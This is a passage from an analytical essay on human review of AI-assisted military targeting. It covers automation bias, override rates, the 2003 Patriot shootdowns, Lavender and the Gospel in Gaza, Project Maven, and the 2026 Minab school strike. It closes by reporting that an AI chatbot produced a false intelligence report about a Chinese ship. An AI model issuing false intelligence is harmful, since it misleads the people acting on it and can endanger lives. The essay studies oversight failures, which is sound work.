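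This would take a lot of staff, because the analyst and the more accurate software in the earlier example disagree in 38 of every 100 cases. They are also both wrong in six of the 62 cases in which they agree, so the third party should check a random sample of the cases of agreement too.

The rules should not make it harder to refuse a recommendation than to accept it. A prison official who changes a risk level assigned by the RisCanvi program needs another person's approval, but one who confirms it doesn't. Officials disagree with the program only 3.2% of the time. The approval rule may not be the reason, but a rule that encourages agreement is wrong for decisions about force. One person should be able to stop a strike, and if a reviewer objects, at least two people should have to approve it before it goes ahead.

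A refusal must also reach whoever is about to act, which did not happen at Kenwood High School.

### Time per case and cases per reviewer

There is little direct evidence on how long a reviewer needs. Kokje and colleagues report that even professionals commonly get 10% to 20% of face comparisons wrong in ideal conditions, and that people do worse under time pressure.

A minimum review time and a cap on cases only work together. If a shift includes six hours of reviewing and each case needs at least ten minutes, one reviewer can handle 36 cases. If the software produces 100 recommendations, the unit needs three reviewers or has to leave 64 cases waiting. With only a cap, a reviewer could approve all 36 cases in the first half hour. A minimum time prevents that, but without a cap the queue grows and everyone comes under pressure to make exceptions.

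A unit can set the minimum review time by giving reviewers archived cases with known errors, varying the time allowed, and seeing when extra time stops helping them find more errors. A reviewer can still let the timer run while looking elsewhere, so the software should also record whether they opened the images. Soldiers under fire can't wait ten minutes, so the rule needs an exception for immediate danger. A person should have to invoke that exception, and someone else should review each use afterwards.

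### Training with planted errors

Training people only with correct advice can do harm. In another face-matching experiment described by Kokje and colleagues, volunteers completed a round in which the AI was always right and they received feedback on their answers. Afterwards, they relied on the AI more and made more errors when it was wrong. A supplier's demonstration in which the system makes no mistakes could have the same effect on a targeting team.

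Telling people that a system is faulty may not be enough in an emergency. A column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM reports that 95% of participants in the evacuation experiment described earlier followed the robot or stayed beside it. Some did so even though a staff member had told them it was broken. The column recommends giving users a chance to learn how a robot can fail.

Warnings can work in calmer conditions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which most participants classified 60 tissue samples with AI advice and then 25 without it. Participants who were warned about AI errors acquired less of the AI's bias. Such bias is a problem even when reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI's advice, because after months with the software their "independent" answers may reproduce its mistakes. Regular shifts without AI would help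 reveal this.

Planted errors should include both false alarms and real threats that the software fails to flag. They should be mixed with plenty of correct recommendations, or reviewers may start to dismiss all the advice, as many of the Australian cadets did. Kahn and colleagues conclude that reducing automation bias doesn't automatically make people more willing to accept correct advice, so training has to measure both.

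In live work, a planted case must never be able to launch a weapon or send an officer. Reviewers may also start to assume that any surprising case is a test. For lethal decisions, planted errors are safer in separate sessions that use archived material.

Reviewers also need feedback on their real decisions, which Holbrook's volunteers never got and analysts often lack. Police who search someone find out whether there was a gun, but usually nobody checks after a cancelled alert. A separate team could investigate a random sample of both accepted and refused recommendations and tell the reviewers what it found.

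### Testing the arrangement before use

A unit should test the software and its reviewers together on archived cases with known answers. Each case should have three versions: one without AI advice, one with correct advice and one with wrong advice. Each reviewer should see only one version of a case. Comparing the results shows how much correct advice improves reviewers' judgments and how much wrong advice worsens them.

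The same method can show whether advice makes reviewers treat some groups more harshly. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* asked people whether to send medical help or the police to men in a mental health crisis, and randomly varied the men's race and religion while keeping the rest of each case the same. A targeting unit could vary clothing or neighbourhood in the same way.

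The next step is to run the software's real output through the full procedure. Suppose reviewers judge 200 simulated cases, 80 of them threats and 120 harmless. In each case they record an answer, see the software's recommendation and decide again. The software is right in 174 cases. A reversal is helpful if it replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and harmful if it does the opposite.

| Cases | Right before advice | Helpful reversals | Harmful reversals | Right after advice |
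|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 real threats | 56 | 16 | 2 | 70 |
| 120 harmless | 108 | 3 | 9 | 102 |
| All 200 | 164 (82%) | 19 | 11 | 172 (86%) |

Accuracy rises from 82% to 86% and missed threats fall from 24 to 10, but wrongful uses of force rise from 12 to 18. Having 14 fewer missed threats and six more wrongful uses of force is worse overall if each wrongful use counts more than 2.3 times as heavily as a missed threat (14 ÷ 6). At the ratio of nine used earlier, the advice clearly does more harm than good.

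The result also depends on the share of cases that are real threats. If only one case in ten were a real threat and people made errors at the same rates, the advice would reduce accuracy from 88% to about 85%. The test should use a realistic share of threats, or the unit should recalculate the results for the share it encounters.

Even 200 cases may be too few. Among the harmless cases, nine reversals were harmful and three were helpful. If the advice were equally likely to produce harmful and helpful reversals, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 15% of the time. With four times as many cases and the same proportions, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

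The unit should also count how many chances reviewers had to make each kind of reversal. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) separates cases in which only the AI was right from those in which only the person was right. When the two agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. Suppose that, in the example, only the software was right in 27 cases and only the reviewers were right in 17. The reviewers would then have accepted the correction in 19 of the 27 (70%) but kept their right answer in only six of the 17 (35%). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of recent research, finds that researchers measure people's reliance on their own abilities as well as on the AI's.

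Advice can do more good than harm overall when the software is right most of the time. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who used AI to review court judgments against parties who had not responded caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the gains from correct advice outweighed the losses from wrong advice. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from an office task in which a court can set aside a mistaken judgment, whereas a killing is irreversible.

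### What an override rate can and can't reveal

Officials may be tempted to use the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers refuse, as a measure of human control. It combines three quantities:

override rate = (software's error rate × share of errors caught) + (share of advice that is correct × share of correct advice refused)

Suppose that reviewers override 2% of recommendations, and that every recommendation they override is wrong. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewers are catching every error. If it is wrong 20% of the time, they are catching only one error in ten, and 18% of all recommendations are wrong and go through.

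A higher override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are finding the errors either. In the 200-case example, reviewers overrode the software 14 times (7%). The overrides stopped only six of its 26 errors, and the other eight overrides rejected correct advice. A systematic review cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that people under-relied on AI more often than they over-relied on it, although this varied considerably with the context.

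RisCanvi's 3.2% is hard to interpret for the same reason. Only 18% of high-risk prisoners reoffended, but "high risk" does not mean certain to reoffend, so officials had no reason to overturn the other 82% of those labels.

A falling override rate is ambiguous too. The software may have improved, or reviewers may have stopped checking after a run of successes, as Ullrich and colleagues found with the robot that fed the cat. Planted errors can help distinguish these explanations. If reviewers still catch 90% of them while overriding fewer real recommendations, better software is a plausible explanation. If they now catch only 50%, their attention has slipped. Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse, since reviewers could meet it by refusing good advice.

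## Machine-recommended targets before 2026

In the best-known cases of machine-recommended targeting before 2026, a person approved the attack or at least could have stopped it. Several official inquiries examined what the crews knew when American Patriot missiles shot down two aircraft in 2003, so those cases show most clearly how much people checked first. For Israel's target lists in Gaza, most of the detail comes from anonymous officers. Evidence about early American use of AI comes mainly from a journalist's book and counts of civilian deaths.

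### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot air-defence system follows rules that programmers wrote, unlike newer software that learns from data. Its computers track objects by radar, classify them and show the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification request and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

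The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had very little to check the symbol against (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The Patriot crew also lacked the codes for an identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's equipment for a second, encrypted signal had a fault, probably a power failure, that the aircrew didn't know about. The Patriot crew took the lack of a signal as a sign of an enemy, though a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would not have sent one either.

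The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were broad enough to match the Tornado's descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Army had also trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. If the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the aircraft had been a missile. Narrower criteria and a working data link would have made the crew safer without taking up any of the minute they had to decide.

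Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, counted 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. Patriots wrongly fired on two of those flights, or about one in 20,000, but those two made up 18% of the 11 engagements. None of the nine enemy missiles caused any damage, which helps to explain why crews trusted the system.

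After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that they left the system in automatic mode but switched the launchers to standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, writes that this safeguard failed on 2 April, when radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

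US Central Command gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), in which operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. They grew more confident as their reports matched, and the centre ordered the launch. If so, they treated several readings from the same type of system as independent evidence. Human approval added little protection in either this account or Hawley's, in which nobody decided to fire.

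An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, but Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, whereas Hawley argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

In 1992, Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode. After 2003, the Army began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was not much longer and that similar errors still occurred in tests. Hawley concluded that a highly automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice, even if the rules require human control.

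### How Lavender and the Gospel produced targets

Israel used software to propose targets in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. A system called the Gospel proposes buildings, and one called Lavender proposes people. The most detailed public account of Lavender is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

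By their account, Lavender learned patterns from data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose the cut-off score for listing someone, and lowering it made the list longer. +972 Magazine reported that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, and that the list reached as many as 37,000 people. A third program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a listed person came home, often to their family, according to The Conversation.

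Less is public about how the Gospel selects a building. An earlier +972 investigation, excerpted by Longreads (2023), reported that the system could generate targets almost automatically. According to Just Security, the military said its "target factory" completed more than 12,000 targets in the first 27 days, or about 440 a day. That total doesn't separate targets generated by software from the rest.

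Officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's recommendations before authorising a bombing, according to an extract in Longreads (2024). They used the time mainly to confirm that the target was male, and did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. Because the armed groups' fighters are men, this check could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man.

The Israeli military disputes this account. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the military's statement that information systems are "merely tools for analysts", who must independently verify that each target is lawful. The military also denied using AI that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes its reply, which described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

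The two accounts are partly compatible, since an army can require independent verification while its officers, facing a long queue, spend 20 seconds on it. But the army's denial that any AI predicted who was a terrorist contradicts the six officers. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully settle such questions without access to the systems. Logs of how long each reviewer spent on each recommendation, which files they opened and how many recommendations they refused would settle most of them.

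### What the 10% error rate measured

The officers said the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. According to Abraham, the figure came from a manual check of several hundred people the software had marked. The checkers judged that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved wide use of the list. The 10% is therefore the share of listed people who were wrongly included, which corresponds to a positive predictive value of 90%.

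On a list of 37,000 people, a 10% error rate means 3,700 people listed by mistake. The true number could differ considerably, because the sample was small. For example, if the checkers had examined 300 people and found 30 mistakes, the error rate could plausibly be from 7% to 14%, or about 2,600 to 5,100 people. A supplier could have advertised the same result as a false-positive rate of less than one in 500, because 3,700 is about 0.16% of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents.

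The check also missed some kinds of error. It tested whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civilian government, so an affiliated person was not necessarily a fighter. One of Abraham's sources said the data used to train Lavender had included civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same loose definition or the same files, they would have repeated some of the software's mistakes. Their result applied only to the cut-off in use at the time, and a lower cut-off would probably have added more doubtful cases. The check did not cover mistakes made after a person was listed, such as bombing a home the target had already left. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza, including programs for choosing targets, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

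According to Abraham's sources, Lavender sometimes marked people who had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. A longer review might have caught some of these errors, because an analyst could have compared identity numbers or checked the phone's history.

Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take almost 6,200 hours, which 50 reviewers working six hours a day could finish in three weeks. An army could therefore have reviewed each person properly, but doing so would have slowed the bombing.

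### Machine error and permitted deaths

Much of the reported harm to civilians would have occurred even if the software had made no mistakes. Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 in an attack on a senior commander. According to Fortune (2024), the army had previously limited such attacks to senior operatives whom it had vetted. The IDF, Israel's military, says that it strikes only military targets and follows the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

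Suppose an army bombs 1,000 homes from a list with a 10% error rate, and each strike kills the listed person and five civilian bystanders. The strikes kill 5,100 civilians, made up of 5,000 bystanders and 100 wrongly listed people. If perfect software removed the 100 mistaken targets and nobody replaced them, 4,500 civilians would still die, only 12% fewer. If the army instead kept the imperfect list but refused any strike likely to kill more than one bystander, at most 1,100 civilians would die, at least 78% fewer. In this invented example, an inquiry that looked only for wrongly listed targets would miss most of the civilian deaths.

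A source quoted in the earlier +972 investigation said the army knew how many civilians a strike on each home would kill. If so, checking the target's identity more carefully would not have prevented those deaths, because someone would have had to refuse a strike on a correctly identified militant.

The software and the policy also reinforced each other. Just Security notes that Israel ran out of targets in earlier wars, whereas it attacked about 25,000 targets in just over two months of this war, more than four times as many as in previous wars in Gaza. A high limit on civilian deaths does far more damage when an army can apply it to thousands of homes. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* also concludes that AI was not the only cause of the civilian deaths.

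### Project Maven and the strike near Barisha

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because the military was collecting more video and other data than its analysts could use. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the project's first director, told an interviewer that analysts had been spending 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it.

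Maven played a part in a deadly strike in October 2019, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars study that draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in north-western Syria. While most American surveillance was focused on the compound, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

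A man named Barakat was about 300 metres from the raid, going home from work at an olive press with two friends. He told the American broadcaster NPR that helicopters arrived and suddenly hit them. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected the claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

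Barakat's account is on the record, but the claim about Maven's role comes from Manson's reporting. No public document shows what the commander saw, how long the decision took or what anyone did to find out who was in the vehicle. There was a vehicle on the road, so Maven's detection may have been accurate, but the vehicle's speed and direction could not show whether the people inside were fighters coming to defend al-Baghdadi or farm workers going home.

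That part of the decision needed positive identification. If a drone had recorded the road, someone could have played back the video to see where the vehicle had come from. There might not have been time for this, and if the men had been fighters, the alert could have saved American soldiers. But an alert that draws attention to one vehicle during a raid can easily look like evidence that the vehicle is dangerous.

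### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Maven reached a base used by US special forces in Somalia in December 2017. In November 2026, Airwars used its own records of alleged US strikes and reported harm to civilians to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
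|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19 or so. The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous to civilians is weak. One in seven is about nine of the 64 earlier strikes and one in five is about 31 of the 153 later ones, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in four.

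The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived. President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths in each. Maven may also have increased the number of strikes, because it was meant to find more targets faster, but Airwars could not tell which strikes had used it.

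The counts are uncertain. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the data from before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, so the source changed halfway through the "after" period. On the same page, Airwars estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007. The table's minimums total 104 for just four years, so the comparison probably includes strikes that Airwars is less sure were American. By contrast, US Africa Command in early 2020 acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia from more than a decade of strikes and raids, according to The Intercept (2020).

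The public figures on Maven's accuracy don't settle the matter either. Bot Mutiny cites Manson's report that the first models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes fewer than 10%. But Maven's developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of video from Somalia, so the models may have worked better there. Palantir told Airwars that the technology is critical to protecting civilians.

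Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. That is a fair response to claims that AI makes strikes more precise, but the comparison can't show that Maven increased harm either. Monthly figures could show whether the rise began when the rules changed or when Maven was introduced. Comparing strikes with and without Maven under the same rules would be much better.

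### A strike with no record of whether AI was used

Even the US military may be unable to make that comparison. It struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on the night of 2 February 2024, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify them. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that one strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent the family a letter of condolence.

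When Airwars asked whether AI had contributed to the mistake, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those the technology officer had described. If that is true, nobody can establish whether the software mislabelled the car, whether an analyst checked the label, or whether the car was a correct target and the error was failing to notice a bystander.

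Investigators of the Tornado shootdown had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and witness statements. An equivalent record for an AI-advised strike would include what the software displayed, what the reviewer opened, what the reviewer decided, and when each step happened.

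## AI-assisted intelligence and targeting in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US officials have told reporters that American forces carried out the strike, but the US government has not formally accepted responsibility. According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late November. Most of the evidence about AI's part in the strike therefore comes from anonymous officials, who don't all agree.

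### How a school stayed on the target list

The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, occupied a building that had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. A fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. In satellite images, The New York Times (2026) also found that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

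An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to MIDB, the official database from which the military develops targets, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. MIDB dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. It still had a military code when the Defense Intelligence Agency passed the target to Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

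The target was reportedly based on satellite images that were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. Commercial images from 2018 already showed the bright walls and a football pitch, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting on the Pentagon inquiry. If both dates are right, someone looking for a school might have recognised one even in the old images, although the military's images may have been less clear than the commercial ones.

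Central Command had further chances to find the mistake. Reviewers normally look over a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike. If something seems odd, they can have computer-vision software compare old and new images (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Commanders can also order target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target but is optional under US doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested the image comparison or the vetting.

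The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources described repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence. Senior military officials reportedly ignored the warnings.

The large number of targets made them harder to check. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, or about 430 a day. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that reviewers have so little time that mistakes are inevitable. This lack of time is a serious problem for targets that appear during the fighting, but the Minab building had stood in the same place for years and had probably been on the list for a long time.

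A short check of every first-day target would have been feasible. At ten minutes each, 1,000 targets take about 167 hours, which seven people could have covered in the 48 hours before the war by each working two 12-hour shifts. Ten minutes might have been enough to identify the school at Minab, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. Full vetting would have taken longer, and the number of reviewers is not public. Still, the pace of the first day does not explain why nobody had done a simple search beforehand.

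At about 9:40 on the morning of the attack, teachers learned that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. The news agency AP reconstructed the events from interviews, video and satellite images. It describes a father who collected his son, set off for the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, but AP could not verify the number.

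### Counting the dead

The death toll differs by source. AP gives the hospital's count, Iranian state media's figure and the results of Airwars' months-long investigation. Crust News gives the final count from Minab's prosecutor. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites the count from a UN fact-finding mission, which also found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. An early American report, Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, put the toll at 175 or more.

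| Who counted | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, on the first day | At least 108 bodies | Not given |
| Iranian state media, soon afterwards | 168 | Not given |
| Gizmodo, in March | At least 175 | "Most of them" |
| Minab's prosecutor, final count | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars | 157 named, up to 168 in total | 123 |
| UN mission | 157 | Not given |

The figures of 156 and 157 are the best supported. Airwars identified its 157 victims by name, and the prosecutor's count of 156 lists 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The hospital's figure was an early estimate that the doctors thought too low. Iranian officials have continued to use 168, which Airwars treats as the upper limit. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, although many reports describe the school as a girls'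 school.

### What Maven contributed

Maven proposes targets and weapons, and uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. The Decoder writes that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

Reports disagree about what the software did at Minab. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot like Claude was apparently not decisive in choosing it. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself.

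All three statements could be true. The compound was probably on a target list that Central Command had built over decades. Maven could have taken it from that list, ranked it and proposed a weapon, even if no chatbot or image detector had identified it. A person looking at the screen would still have seen a recommendation to strike it. Maven's logs could show whether this happened, but they are not public.

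David Petraeus, a retired US general, has said he believes a human made the final decision. That is likely, since US procedure requires it, but Petraeus was giving an opinion. His statement also doesn't establish what that person could see. If the screen showed only the military code, the approval added no information about the building.

### Why bad data and overtrust can both be true

In March, most accounts blamed old information. Reuters (2026) cited two sources on outdated targeting data, and The Washington Post (2026) described a probable intelligence error on the target list. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, interviewed by Albergotti for the news site Semafor, blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software could have compared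 satellite images or searched the internet.

The argument is plausible, but it is about what AI could have done if someone had used it for that purpose. US forces had AI that day, but no account mentions a warning from it about the school.

In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found three causes: flawed intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI. According to CCTV's summary, some people at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven, and some of them had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence about potential targets. Palantir, which builds Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

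The September account deserves more weight than the March one because it draws on officials who took part in the inquiry and came after months of investigation. But nobody outside the inquiry can check it against the evidence. Officials may prefer to put some of the blame on a machine, and Palantir has a commercial interest in rejecting the account.

The database error explains why the building was labeled as military, and overtrust in Maven helps to explain why nobody removed the label before the missile strike. The staff's trust would have done no harm at Minab if the entry had been correct. They might also have checked the entry themselves if they had known that no person or system was doing so.

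Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten of 1,000 target records are out of date. Reviewers who compare each record with recent sources find eight of them, leaving two wrong targets. If the reviewers instead assume that the software has already done this, they find only two and leave eight. The same bad data can therefore lead to four times as many mistaken strikes when people trust the software to catch errors.

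This is an error of omission, whereas people in most of the experiments described earlier followed a wrong answer. Some staff at Central Command seem to have relied on Maven for a check it did not perform. Palantir implied in its reply that finding such flaws was not its job, and the military added the check only after the strike.

A test of Maven's accuracy would not have revealed the misunderstanding. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon figures in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and under 30% in bad conditions, while human analysts identified 84%. Those figures are old and concern objects in images. Even a perfect score would not show whether the software compares a building's official label with its current use. Before a unit uses such a system, it should write down every check that a target needs and who or what performs each one.

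Palantir's reply is reasonable about who maintains the database, but it does not settle who should have corrected the staff's expectation. Even without better AI, a supplier can show on the screen that the software has not verified a record, and a commander can ask what the absence of a warning means.

### An inquiry that remains unpublished

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the incident, according to CCTV. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran in March, and in early summer he said he did not think American forces had done it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, came closer to an admission when he testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

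The military opened a formal investigation in March. Bloomberg reported in October, according to Crust News, that the investigation had been almost finished for months. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff that the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. CNN reported in July that nobody had ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, although The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes it as delayed.

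The Pentagon responded faster after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, accepting responsibility and giving details in less than a month. Because of the delay over Minab, other units that use Maven cannot learn exactly which check failed. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides.

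### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

The US military keeps no-strike lists of protected places such as schools, hospitals and mosques. One task of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office that Congress ordered created in late 2022, was to update these lists. Hegseth's sharp cuts to the office's staff stopped this work, according to Wes Bryant, who led its assessments of civilian harm. A former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

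The evidence for that conclusion is incomplete. Bryant also said that people at the Pentagon knew before the cuts that the no-strike list was out of date, and the analyst's note from 2019 had gone unread for years under earlier administrations. Nobody has shown that a fully staffed office would have checked this building in time. But the cuts removed one of the few groups whose main task was to look for mistakes like this one. If its staff had listed the school using their own sources, the no-strike list would have contradicted the target database, which could have stopped the strike.

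The staff shortage went beyond that office. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

More AI could fill part of this gap if armed forces asked for it. Lewis said that in his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that merely copies current military tasks can speed up such errors, and that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

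### Central Command's new checks

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command also uses more public information about civilian activity and has tightened the rules for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

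The independence of the AI check depends on its sources. If a report was copied from the database entry, its agreement with the entry is almost no evidence that the entry is correct. A business listing or a recent commercial photograph comes from a separate source and can reveal an old mistake, so the additional public information is probably the most valuable of the changes. It would have had a good chance of exposing the error at Minab, where both kinds of evidence existed.

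Public information can also be incomplete or false. A village school may not appear on any map. Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war, which would make recent local information harder to find. An enemy could register a barracks as a clinic. Analysts should therefore investigate a flagged target instead of having it removed automatically, and they should not treat the absence of a flag as proof that a building is military.

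The new function could also strengthen the habit that contributed to the strike. Some staff expected Maven to flag old data before it was built to do so, and now they have more reason to. In the invented example above, suppose the new check catches eight of the ten outdated records and reviewers find only a fifth of the rest. Fewer than two wrong targets then remain, slightly better than careful reviewers achieved without the check. If the check catches only three and reviewers again find a fifth of the rest, between five and six wrong targets remain, which is much worse than careful reviewers alone.

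Central Command can test which case is closer to the truth. It could give Maven old entries for buildings whose use is known to have changed, count how many the software flags, and then count how many of the missed entries the command's reviewers catch. No results from such a test are public.

A flag in Maven may also fail to reach the people who need it, because the software cannot correct the military's official databases by itself. An analyst who confirms that a target is a school must still have someone change the original entry. Otherwise the correction, like the accurate note from 2019, could be stored where the next planner doesn't look.

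### The Chinese ship

The false information at Minab came from a database that people maintained, whereas an AI chatbot produced the false report behind the near-boarding of a Chinese ship mentioned earlier. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, revealed that the report had circulated in the US military that spring. It stated that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

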